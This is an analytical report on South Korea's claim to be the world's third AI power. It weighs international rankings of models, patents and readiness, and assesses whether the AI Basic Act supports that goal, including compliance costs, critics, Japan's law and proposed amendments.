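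| Place | Notable models, 2025 | Compared with the US | Population | Models per 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 100% | 340 million | 1.5 |
| China | 30 | 60% | 1,410 million | 0.2 |
| South Korea | 5 | 10% | 52 million | 1.0 |
| Canada | 1 | 2% | 41 million | 0.2 |
| France | 1 | 2% | 68 million | 0.1 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 2% | 69 million | 0.1 |
| Hong Kong | 1 | 2% | 7.5 million | 1.3 |

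Korea ranks third but is far behind the top two countries, with a tenth as many models as the United States and a sixth as many as China. It is 25 models behind China and only four ahead of Canada.

Per person, Korea produced almost five times as many models as China and two-thirds as many as the United States. It ranks third per person, as it does by total count, but behind the United States and Hong Kong rather than the United States and China. With the revised counts of 59 models for the United States, 35 for China and 8 for Korea, Korea would move ahead of Hong Kong into second place.

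Korea looks even stronger when measured by patents per person. It had 14.31 AI patents per 100,000 people in 2024, the most in the world, compared with 6.95 in China and 4.68 in the United States, according to Say Hi Korean (2026). But multiplying by population gives roughly 7,400 patents for Korea, 16,000 for the United States and 98,000 for China. Luxembourg ranked second per person with 12.25, which amounts to only about 80 patents.

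Totals matter more than per-person figures for the government's goal of becoming an AI power, because a company choosing a model doesn't care how many people live in the country that made it. Per-person figures are useful for judging how well a country uses its people and money.

### Stanford's country ranking

Sha Sajadieh, who leads the AI Index, told ZDNet Korea that the Index doesn't rank countries overall and that a country's position depends on the indicator. She put Korea in the leading group because of its patents, skilled people, chips and robotics, but said its models had not reached the top of the global benchmarks the Index follows.

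Stanford publishes a separate overall ranking in its Global AI Vibrancy Tool. The November 2024 edition combined 42 indicators, including journal articles, private investment and AI laws passed, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024). Korea ranked seventh.

Korea was fourth in a later edition, based on data for 2024. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives the scores:

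| Country | Score |
|---|---|
| United States | 78.60 |
| China | 36.95 |
| India | 21.59 |
| South Korea | 17.24 |
| United Kingdom | 16.64 |

Korea's score was 22% of the United States' and less than half of China's, and Britain trailed Korea by only 0.6 points. Some of Korea's rise may come from changes to Stanford's tool. Outlook Business puts India seventh in 2023, but the November 2024 edition had it fourth, so Stanford has probably recalculated the older results.

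The science ministry noted that Korea came second in the G20 for AI legislation passed between 2016 and 2025, and that Stanford had cited the AI Basic Act, according to MLex's *South Korea ranks third in notable AI models* (2026). Counting laws is an odd way to measure AI strength, because a law counts in a country's favor even if it achieves nothing.

### Artificial Analysis and the "clear third place"

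On 26 August 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis wrote that Korea had "once again secured a clear third place" behind the United States and China. Kim (2026), in *AAII*, reports that the company credited Korean talent, public investment and the incentives of the state's model contest. This assessment is probably the best evidence for third place because it is based on what the models can do rather than how many there are.

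The company based its verdict on its Intelligence Index, on which Motif's model scored 47, Upstage's 42, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31. Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026) reports that Motif's and Upstage's scores were the highest of any models from outside the United States and China. It gives a score of 63 for a leading model from the American company Anthropic.

Chinese companies were also ahead. In mid-August the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) listed open models from Zhipu and DeepSeek at 53 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B at 52. Alibaba's model has 27 billion parameters, less than a tenth of Motif's 314 billion, although Motif's model uses only 13 billion at a time.

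Motif's score was about 75% of the American score and 89% of the best of these Chinese ones. In January, the best Korean entry in the state's contest had reached only 64% of the American level. Korea was third and catching up, but "close behind" would overstate its position, particularly for LG, whose score was half of Anthropic's.

The gap looks smaller by Bae's preferred measure, the delay in years. The best American models had scored about 50 in January 2026, so Motif was at least seven months behind them in August. If the tests stayed roughly the same and the true delay is not far above this minimum, it is much nearer to Bae's target of half a year than to the 1.3 years he started from. But a seven-month delay can still mean a large difference in ability when models improve quickly, and the leading American score rose by about 13 points in that time.

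The model that put Korea third came from Motif, which had lost state support eight days earlier when the ministry eliminated it from its contest. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) called Motif's entry the best open model from outside China. Artificial Analysis emphasised that several Korean companies now build competitive models, and Upstage's score of 42 would have kept Korea third without Motif.

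Ha Jung-woo, now a vice chair of the Strategy Committee, claimed that Korea had passed the United States to become second in open-weight models. Ranking second in August was a real achievement, but the comparison leaves out Korea's strongest competitors because American companies keep their best models closed.

Edaily points out that the Intelligence Index is a single combined score that depends on the choice of tests and captures little about Korean-language ability, specialised industrial work, cost or speed. Artificial Analysis's praise for the contest also deserves less weight because its own index supplied a quarter of the points. This is no reason to doubt the scores, since anyone can test open models.

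The Arena leaderboard ranks models by asking users to choose the better of two models' answers. Stanford HAI (2026) lists no Korean company in the top tier in March 2026. The six companies it names are Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI from the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek from China.

### BCG's leading group

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) sorts economies into groups instead of ranking them individually. BCG's *Execution, Not Ambition, Now Separates AI Economies* (2026), a press release of 20 October, announced that Japan and South Korea had joined its top group, the "AI pioneers". The other members are the United States, China, Britain, Singapore and Canada (이, 2026, *한국 'AI 선도국' 진입…BCG "산업 성과로 연결할 때"*).

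BCG assessed more than 75 economies on their exposure to AI, meaning how much it could change their industries and jobs, and their readiness, meaning how well they can use the opportunity. Readiness covers six areas: national goals, skills, policy and regulation, investment, research, and the wider business ecosystem.

In 2026 BCG added indicators for computing, home-grown models and regulation, according to ZDNet Korea. Korea had spent heavily on computing and home-grown models. Ha presented Korea's change of group as international recognition of the government's model project and GPU purchases, and he is probably right that they helped. But nobody can tell from the change of group alone how much Korea improved and how much the new indicators favoured it.

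BCG also has a commercial interest, since it sells advice to governments and presents the matrix to policymakers on the web page for its public-sector work. In October it said that countries had enough ambition and now needed to carry out their plans, which consultants offer to help with. The result is partly marketing, though it may still be fair.

Even if BCG's assessment is entirely accurate, it doesn't show whether Korea is in the top three, because its top group has seven members. In 2024 that group had five, and Korea was not one of them.

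### Rankings that place Korea lower

The Swiss business school IMD ranked Korea 10th of 70 economies in digital and AI competitiveness in November 2026, up from 18th a year earlier. The United States came first, Singapore second, Canada fifth, China seventh and Japan 19th, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea ranks 10th place in global AI, digital competitiveness* (2026).

Within the ranking, Korea placed first for research spending as a share of the economy and third for technology and infrastructure. It placed only 27th for governance, as EconoTimes' *South Korea Climbs to 10th* (2026) reports.

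This ranking measures something broader than AI power, so it doesn't refute the government's claim. China is one of the two undisputed AI powers but ranked seventh. Canada fell from first to fifth in one year, a drop that changes in its AI industry can't easily explain.

Countries rank differently on AI use. In the second quarter of 2026, 40.6% of Koreans used generative AI, ranking the country 12th, according to Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*. The United States ranked 24th, with 28.3% adoption, in figures that The Next Web (2026) took from Stanford's report. A country can evidently lead in building AI without leading in everyday use. Adoption is therefore a poor measure of AI power, but it is a good measure of whether citizens benefit, which a government might reasonably care about more than its rank.

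Korean officials can also cite city rankings. Jhoo (2026) reports in *Seoul claims top spot in global AI adoption* that Seoul came third of 57 cities in an index by the British newspaper The Observer, and first for putting AI into practice. Seoul is by far the strongest part of the country for AI, so its ranking is a poor guide to Gwangju or a factory town.

### Do chips and robots count?

A country could make the memory for the world's AI chips and fill its factories with robots without ever having trained a good model. It would not appear on Stanford's list of notable models or in the Intelligence Index, even though the leading AI companies would struggle without it.

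If controlling a vital component makes a country an AI power, Taiwan has a stronger claim to third place than Korea. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, though Taiwan is not among the seven places in Stanford's chart of notable models.

Korea's equivalent is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor. SK Hynix and Samsung are leading producers. At a Korea Times roundtable in October 2026, several experts argued that Korea should make itself indispensable to the United States and China instead of simply trying to catch up with them. Nam (2026), in *[ROUNDTABLE] Korea's blueprint*, reports that one of them, Kim Sung-han, thought Korea's position relied heavily on high-bandwidth memory and wanted the country to develop advanced chip packaging too.

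Memory chips give Korea bargaining power, because an American government considering cutting Korea off from frontier models would have to think about its own supply of those chips. This protects Korea's access to other countries' AI, though customers can eventually develop other suppliers. Making memory chips also doesn't give Korea its own AI models to answer patients' questions or find security holes.

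Robot use is weaker evidence of Korea's standing in AI. Korea has the most industrial robots per manufacturing worker, but the science ministry's own summary of the AI Index ranks it fourth for industrial robot adoption, presumably because that ranking uses the total number of robots. Robots that repeat a single task, such as the same weld, also add little to a country's AI strength.

It could still be a good starting point. Lim Jong-in, a former presidential adviser on cybersecurity, told the roundtable that shipbuilders could record their experienced welders' skills as data for training humanoid robots. He also warned against giving up on frontier models. The lawmaker Lee Jun-seok thought specialised machines might suit factories better than humanoids, and recalled a Chinese exhibition where toilet-cleaning robots drew the most buyers.

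Sajadieh thinks Korea has all the ingredients for competitive models but hasn't yet combined them. She sees scale as Korea's main obstacle and recommends specialised models for fields such as manufacturing, defence and science. She admits that current indicators can't separate countries' AI and hardware abilities precisely, and plans to add measures of physical AI, on which Korea may do better than it does on language models.

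Chips and robots should count when judging whether Korea belongs to a leading group of AI countries, because that depends on its overall position, but not when judging whether Korean models are third in the world. If the government includes hardware in its definition, it also has to compare Korea with Taiwan and Japan on hardware, which makes third place less certain.

### The rivals for third place

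No other country has a clearly stronger claim to third place than Korea, but several rank above it on at least one measure. A dash in the table means that the economy does not appear in published accounts of that ranking.

| Economy | Notable models, 2025 | Stanford's country ranking, November 2024 | BCG's top group, 2026 | IMD, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 5 | 7th | Yes | 10th |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 3rd | Yes | – |
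| France | 1 | 6th | No | – |
| Canada | 1 | – | Yes | 5th |
| Japan | – | 9th | Yes | 19th |
| Singapore | – | 10th | Yes | 2nd |
| United Arab Emirates | – | 5th | No | – |

Britain is the hardest case. DeepMind, one of the world's best AI laboratories, is in London, but Google owns it, and Stanford counts its models as Google's when it compares organisations. Britain is much stronger than its single notable model suggests if the measure is where researchers work, but Korea has the better claim if it is who controls the models, which is Bae's concern.

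The order can change quickly. France had three notable models in 2024 to Korea's one, but a year later Korea led five to one. Canada has done well in competitiveness rankings but has only one notable model. Japan joined BCG's top group with Korea and has a much larger economy, but it has fewer than a third as many AI patents per person as Korea and no model in Stanford's 2025 chart.

The Gulf states are rich and quick to use AI. In the United Arab Emirates, 54% of people use generative AI, well above the Korean figure, and Stanford HAI attributes the country's fifth place in the November 2024 country ranking partly to heavy investment in research institutes. BCG, however, rated the Emirates only a "contender" in 2024, according to Zawya, and did not include it among its pioneers two years later. A rich state can buy GPUs faster than it can train engineers, but it could overtake Korea on models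 within a few years if it hires enough engineers from abroad.

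## Whether the law is the foundation of the goal

When Artificial Analysis placed Korean models third in August 2026, the AI Basic Act had been in force for seven months. The timing proves little, because the models came out of a contest that began in 2025. It is more useful to write out science minister Bae Kyung-hoon's claim, that the law is a "critical institutional foundation" for the top-three goal, as an argument:

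1. Korea can reach the goal only if the state acts and its ministries work together.
2. The state needs a statute to act in this way.
3. The AI Basic Act is that statute.
4. The Act's duties cost companies less than its promotional measures give them.

If the first three premises are true, Korea needs the Act, but the Act could still leave the industry worse off if the fourth is false. Bae may have meant only that the law helps.

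### Does Korea need coordinated state action?

The United States and China became the leading AI powers without a comprehensive AI law. American companies built their lead mainly with private capital and researchers from around the world. Chinese companies also invested heavily, with help from state funds and local governments. The European Union passed the first comprehensive AI law, but none of its members has a better claim to third place than Korea, so having such a law doesn't guarantee success.

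But Korea may need the state more than the leaders did, because of the shortage of talent and capital that Ahn describes in The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party* (2026). Few Korean startups could have paid for a thousand advanced GPUs themselves, and Artificial Analysis partly credited public investment for Korea's third place.

AI policy also needs coordination. According to Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Act's core purpose is to bring together AI policies that were scattered across ministries. Data held by public bodies are an example, because no company can make one ministry share its files with another. The interior ministry began testing a data-sharing system in September 2026. 김 reports that it now serves 848 public bodies, which had registered 54,768 shared datasets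 by October.

But the Act has not solved the problem. On 2 October 2026, more than eight months after it took effect, President Lee's senior secretary for AI, Lee Hae-min, said that barriers between ministries still slow good policies (박, 2026, *이해민 AI수석 “부처 간 칸막이 없애야”…CAIO협의회 첫 주재*). The premise is reasonable for a country in Korea's position, but so far money has probably mattered more than coordination.

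### Does the state need a statute?

Most of the large measures began before 22 January 2026.

| Measure | Start | Main legal basis at the start |
|---|---|---|
| AI Hub for training data | 2018 | Ministry programme |
| Gwangju AI cluster | 2020 | National and city budgets |
| Presidential AI committee | September 2024 | Presidential decree |
| AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Existing government powers |
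| Tax credits for AI | February 2025 | Tax law |
| Independent model project | June 2025 | Budget and a public call |
| First large GPU purchase | July 2025 | Supplementary budget |
| National Growth Fund | December 2025 | Korea Development Bank Act |
| **AI Basic Act takes effect** | **22 January 2026** | |
| First master plan approved | February 2026 | AI Basic Act |
| Priority for AI in public purchasing | July 2026 | AI Basic Act |
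| Faster permits for data centres | March 2027 (due) | Special act on data centres |
| Duty to share state-funded training data | April 2027 (due) | AI Basic Act |

The Safety Institute's opening date comes from Lee, who notes in a Stimson Center paper that the institute opened before the Assembly passed the Act. The master plan comes after the cutoff date only because it was approved months after drafting began.

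The Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, so officials may have launched the 2025 programmes because they knew a law was coming. But they used budgets and other statutes to launch them, and could have done so even if the Assembly had rejected the bill.

A better reply is that a statute lasts longer than a government. The committee's legal basis is no longer just a presidential decree, and even a future science minister with no interest in AI will have to write a master plan.

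This protection is fairly weak. The Act keeps the committee in existence, but the president chairs it, and a president uninterested in AI could neglect it. The top-three goal also survived the change from Yoon to Lee in 2025, before the Act was in force, because both men wanted it. So far, the parties' broad agreement on AI has done more to maintain continuity than any article of the Act.

Some measures do need a statute. Officials' liability to their own institution is a legal matter that a minister can't remove with a guideline, so the December 2025 amendment had to remove it. The general duty to share state-funded training data also needed a law, although spending guidelines can achieve much the same.

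Exemptions from other regulations are a third case, but their main authority comes from a law other than the AI Basic Act. Korea's regulatory sandboxes let a company test a product for a limited time without following certain rules. In May 2026 the science ministry used one to let a hospital project collect video of unconscious trauma patients, with consent afterwards and steps to hide their identities. Kwon Eun-gu, a patent attorney at the law firm Hwawoo, explains in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* (2026) that the AI Basic Act directs the government to support such exemptions actively, but that the exemptions come under a law on information and communications technology.

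Taken literally, the second premise is false. The state could run its most expensive programmes without a new statute, though it needed one for a handful of smaller measures.

### Is the AI Basic Act that statute?

When the government has needed new legal powers for a major measure, the Assembly has usually passed or amended a law other than the AI Basic Act. It wrote a special act for data centres, created the Future Fund through separate legislation, and changed the Personal Information Protection Act to open personal data to AI developers. Article 15 of the AI Basic Act could not have given developers that permission, which requires detailed rules. According to Kwon, a developer must show a public need, take stronger safety measures and obtain the privacy commission's approval.

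The Act also offers little on physical AI, the technology the government favours most. Financial News reports criticism that it has no provisions specifically on physical AI because lawmakers did not anticipate the technology when they drafted the Act. The government can still fund robots under the Act's broad definition of AI technology, but the Act does not establish who is liable when a factory robot injures someone.

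The Act's strongest contribution here is its place among other laws. Digital Today explains that the Act governs AI matters unless another law has special provisions. This gives ministries a common set of definitions and a default place to put new rules. At the November 2026 meeting, Strategy Committee vice chair Ha Jung-woo said that building legislation around the Act would make the rules predictable for companies and reassure the public (Electronic Times).

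The AI Basic Act is a modest foundation for the goal. It can make later laws more consistent, but it does not supply the money, chips or permits that developers need to build better models.

### What compliance costs

Most of the duties sound manageable. In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026), Lee Kwang-wook, another Hwawoo lawyer, reduces them to three questions for a company: where it uses AI, whether the AI affects people's important rights or opportunities, and whether users know they are dealing with AI. An online shop that connects an outside language model to its customer chatbot has duties under the Act, but a company doesn't acquire them just because its employees summarise internal documents with AI.

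The best-known figure on readiness comes from Startup Alliance, an organisation that supports Korean startups. In December 2025 it surveyed 101 local AI startups, and 98% did not feel ready to comply, Lee reports. KoreaTechDesk says the other 2%, about two companies, had a formal compliance framework, which isn't quite the same as feeling ready.

The survey shows that startups were unprepared, but it doesn't measure cost. The companies answered before the government had issued the final Enforcement Decree, so many could not have known exactly what to prepare for. Some may also have had few duties, since most of the requirements don't apply to a startup whose AI is neither high-impact nor generative. An organisation that supports startups also has a reason to publicise their worries.

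The government responded with a grace period. In its draft decree of November 2025, it promised to impose no fines for at least a year after the Act took effect, so fines can start on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. During the grace period, the ministry also plans to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations. At least one lawmaker had wanted to delay the Act itself until January 2029.

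The fines will be small even after the grace period. The maximum fine of 30 million won is about a quarter of what the state paid per GPU in 2025. The EU's maximum of 35 million euros is about 2,000 times as high. For most companies, the main costs will be lawyers, paperwork and product changes, and there is no known estimate of these costs in won.

### What companies said later in the year

Edaily reported in July 2026, six months after the Act took effect, that companies were still complaining about the criteria for high-impact AI. By late September, the ministry's support desk had received 461 online questions, 212 of them about transparency duties such as labels, according to the Electronic Times' *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026). That is about two questions a day nationwide, which suggests steady confusion rather than a crisis, although companies with their own lawyers may never have contacted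 the desk.

On 29 October the Federation of Korean Industries (FKI), which represents large companies, announced that it had sent the science ministry 19 requests for changes. The Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026) describes several:

- AI that a company builds for its own staff or affiliates should not face the same duties as a commercial service, unless it is high-impact.
- If a company turns somebody else's ordinary office AI into a high-impact service, that company should manage the risk.
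- Developers should give safety information to the businesses that use their AI instead of publishing it on a website, since much of it is confidential.
- The definition of generative AI should cover only systems meant to create text, pictures, video and similar material. The current wording could include a model that merely calculates a score or probability.

These are mostly requests for more precise rules, and several are sensible. A "made by AI" label helps someone looking at a realistic photograph much more than it helps a warehouse manager looking at a sales forecast.

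The exemption for in-house AI needs more care. At a seminar covered in ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026), Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, gave the example of a bank that uses its own AI to assess loan applications. The bank provides its customers with loans, not AI, so it could argue that it isn't an AI business under the Act and need not tell applicants about the system. Kang wants the law to rule out that reading. Applicants who don't know that AI was involved can hardly challenge its mistakes. The FKI's proposal would not necessarily create this gap, because it keeps high-impact AI under the stricter rules.

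The government has also been slow to explain what it expects of companies. It published draft notices on the duties for high-impact AI in March and on safety for very powerful models in July, but had finalised neither by the end of October, so companies had to prepare for rules that could still change.

### Do the benefits outweigh the costs?

These costs should be weighed against only the support that depends on the Act, not the government's whole AI budget, because the state would have bought the GPUs and run the model contest without the Act. That support is modest and includes an advantage in public purchasing, protection for officials who buy AI, a new route to the fund of funds and, from 2027, more shared data.

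The benefits and costs also fall on different companies. A startup that sells confirmed software to cities could gain more from one contract than it spends on compliance, but one that makes a hiring tool for private employers must meet the high-impact duties and may get nothing from the purchasing rule. Lee points out that the duties apply regardless of company size, which is hardest on firms without a legal team.

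As long as there are no fines and little enforcement, the Act probably costs the industry as a whole little. It has also delivered few known benefits so far. The fourth premise is therefore unproven, and the answer could change once fines begin and public bodies buy more confirmed products.

### Can regulation attract customers and investors?

Supporters of the Act would argue that its duties can help companies as well as burden them. A hospital may be more willing to buy diagnostic AI if the supplier has to manage risks and keep a doctor in control. KoreaTechDesk suggests that companies with transparent systems could win partners abroad, particularly in Europe and Japan, and that investors may start to consider how well prepared a startup is.

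This is plausible, but KoreaTechDesk names no company that won a customer or an investment because of the Act. The advantage in Europe also depends on which EU rules are in force. The transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, so a Korean company that already labels its output has a head start. But the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems in fields such as hiring and credit scoring until December 2027, so European customers have less reason to demand compliance in those fields now.

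The argument also depends on the rules being clear. Choi Kyoungjin, a law professor at Gachon University, told Financial News that unclear regulation is worse than strict regulation. He criticises the definition of high-impact AI for mixing large effects with high risk. An AI that decides who gets a mortgage always has a large effect on the applicant, even if the risk of a mistake is low.

Choi is right that a company can budget more easily for a strict rule than for a vague one. Ahn instead thinks Korea should lean further towards promotion, because strict rules would do more harm to a country that is behind than to the leaders. But a looser rule that nobody understands would still put off investors, so Korea should clarify the duties before cutting them.

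### Critics who want more protection

Civil society groups think the law already favours industry too much. According to Lee, lawmakers boast that 80% to 90% of the Act is about promotion. The groups object to weak penalties, thresholds that miss real dangers, and the lack of accountability when AI harms someone. South Korea's human rights commission also warned that the unclear decree would probably leave gaps.

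Lee cites Grok, the American company xAI's model, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. The AI Basic Act would require a label on such an image, and xAI could be fined for leaving it out, but a label does little to help the person pictured. Other Korean laws do more, since making sexual deepfakes in order to distribute them is a crime punishable by prison. The Act looks weaker on its own than it does alongside the rest of Korean law.

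양, a researcher at the state-funded Korea Labor Institute, makes a similar criticism from the perspective of welfare recipients. The Act requires companies to tell users about their AI, but a user who objects may have no option except to give up the service, which is a poor option if the service decides who receives benefits. He also notes that the Act reserves the committee's outside seats for AI experts, and wants representatives of people affected by AI to take part.

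Companies complain that the Act is burdensome, and civil society groups complain that it protects too little. Both can be right, since a company may spend weeks documenting its system while a person it wrongly rejects still has no easy way to obtain compensation. Jung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service said at the November seminar that the Act does not adequately cover compensation or the division of responsibility between developers and operators. He wants companies to keep records that let investigators reconstruct an accident, which would help victims and protect a developer who was not at fault.

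### Japan's law without fines

Japan passed its own AI law in 2025 and left out most of what Korean companies complain about. The Japanese Cabinet Office's text of the bill has 28 main articles and no penalties.

| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| National plan | Every three years | Required, with no fixed interval |
| Who writes and approves it | The science minister drafts it and the Strategy Committee approves it | The strategy headquarters drafts it and the Cabinet approves it |
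| Central body | The president, ministers and outside experts | The prime minister and all the other ministers |
| Duties on companies | Labels, risk management and safety measures, depending on the AI | Cooperation with government measures |
| Response to harm | Investigations and fines of up to 30 million won | Investigations, guidance and advice |

Japan's promotional articles are also firmer in one way. They direct the state to take measures on research, skilled people, and shared computing facilities and datasets, whereas Korea's Act says that the state "may" support many things. Like Korea's Act, the Japanese law sets no amounts, so a Japanese government could meet these duties while spending little.

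The comparison shows that a country can have a statutory plan and a powerful central body without fining anyone. Korea could legally have passed the promotional chapters alone. But the Assembly might not have accepted them on their own, if Park is right that civic groups gave their support in return for the safeguards.

Differences in investment and in the companies themselves are a more likely explanation for Korea's lead over Japan in AI models than differences in law. Korea's stricter law can't have caused the lead, because companies released those models before the Act's duties applied. Japan's results don't show that its lighter approach works better, since it had no model on Stanford's 2025 list.

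The Japanese approach also relies on companies caring about their reputation. A large bank will probably follow official advice, but a small foreign company whose app makes fake nude pictures may ignore it. Korea's fine would do little to deter such a company, but the Assembly can raise a fine more easily than create a new system of penalties.

### Amendments that would shift the balance

Of the nine amendment bills that lawmakers introduced in the summer of 2026, seven were with the science committee by 7 August and two were open for public comment. 안 describes these, among others:

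| Sponsor | Proposed change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Hyun, Democratic Party | Companies must limit what AI agents may do and manage the security risks | More duties |
| Chae Hyun-il, Democratic Party | Public bodies must carry out a security review before using AI | More duties for public buyers |
| Kim Sung-won, People Power Party | The state may designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety | More state control |
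| Jeon Jong-deok, Progressive Party | AI that assigns jobs and tasks or manages staff counts as high-impact | More duties |
| Kim Woo-young, Democratic Party | No label for simple editing, such as colour correction or generated backgrounds | Fewer duties |
| Ahn Cheol-soo, People Power Party | Developers add machine-readable labels, and service providers add visible ones | Clearer duties |

The nine also include Lee Hoon-ki's bill on non-personal data. The two largest parties have members on both sides of the debate over how to balance promotion and regulation, so it is not simply a dispute between parties.

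Kim Sung-won's bill could matter most for the top-three goal. If the government's frontier project succeeds, the state could end up designating a model it partly owns as dangerous, so somebody independent of the project would need to make that decision. Jeon's bill would affect far more companies, because many factories that adopt AI will use it to allocate work. It would give workers protection they currently lack, but it could also discourage some of the small manufacturers the government is trying to persuade to adopt AI.

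Kim Woo-young's exemption would save trouble in ordinary photo editing, but it goes too far on backgrounds, because an AI-generated background can place a politician at a rally he never attended. Ahn's bill is more promising, since a developer can build a label into a file but can't control how another company displays it. Jung wants the Assembly to assess the social and economic effects of any new rule before legislating, and such an assessment would be particularly useful for Jeon's bill.

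The science ministry can change much without waiting for the Assembly. It is rewriting its guidelines on high-impact AI and aims to finish in January 2027, or by the end of June at the latest, according to the Seoul Shinmun (2026). The guaranteed year without fines ends on 22 January. If the guidelines are late and the ministry doesn't extend the grace period, it could fine companies for several months under criteria it is still rewriting. Lee would rather introduce enforcement in stages, with higher penalties, than extend the grace period for everyone. The ministry could follow her advice by enforcing the labelling duties first and the rules on high-impact AI after companies have had time to read the new guidelines.
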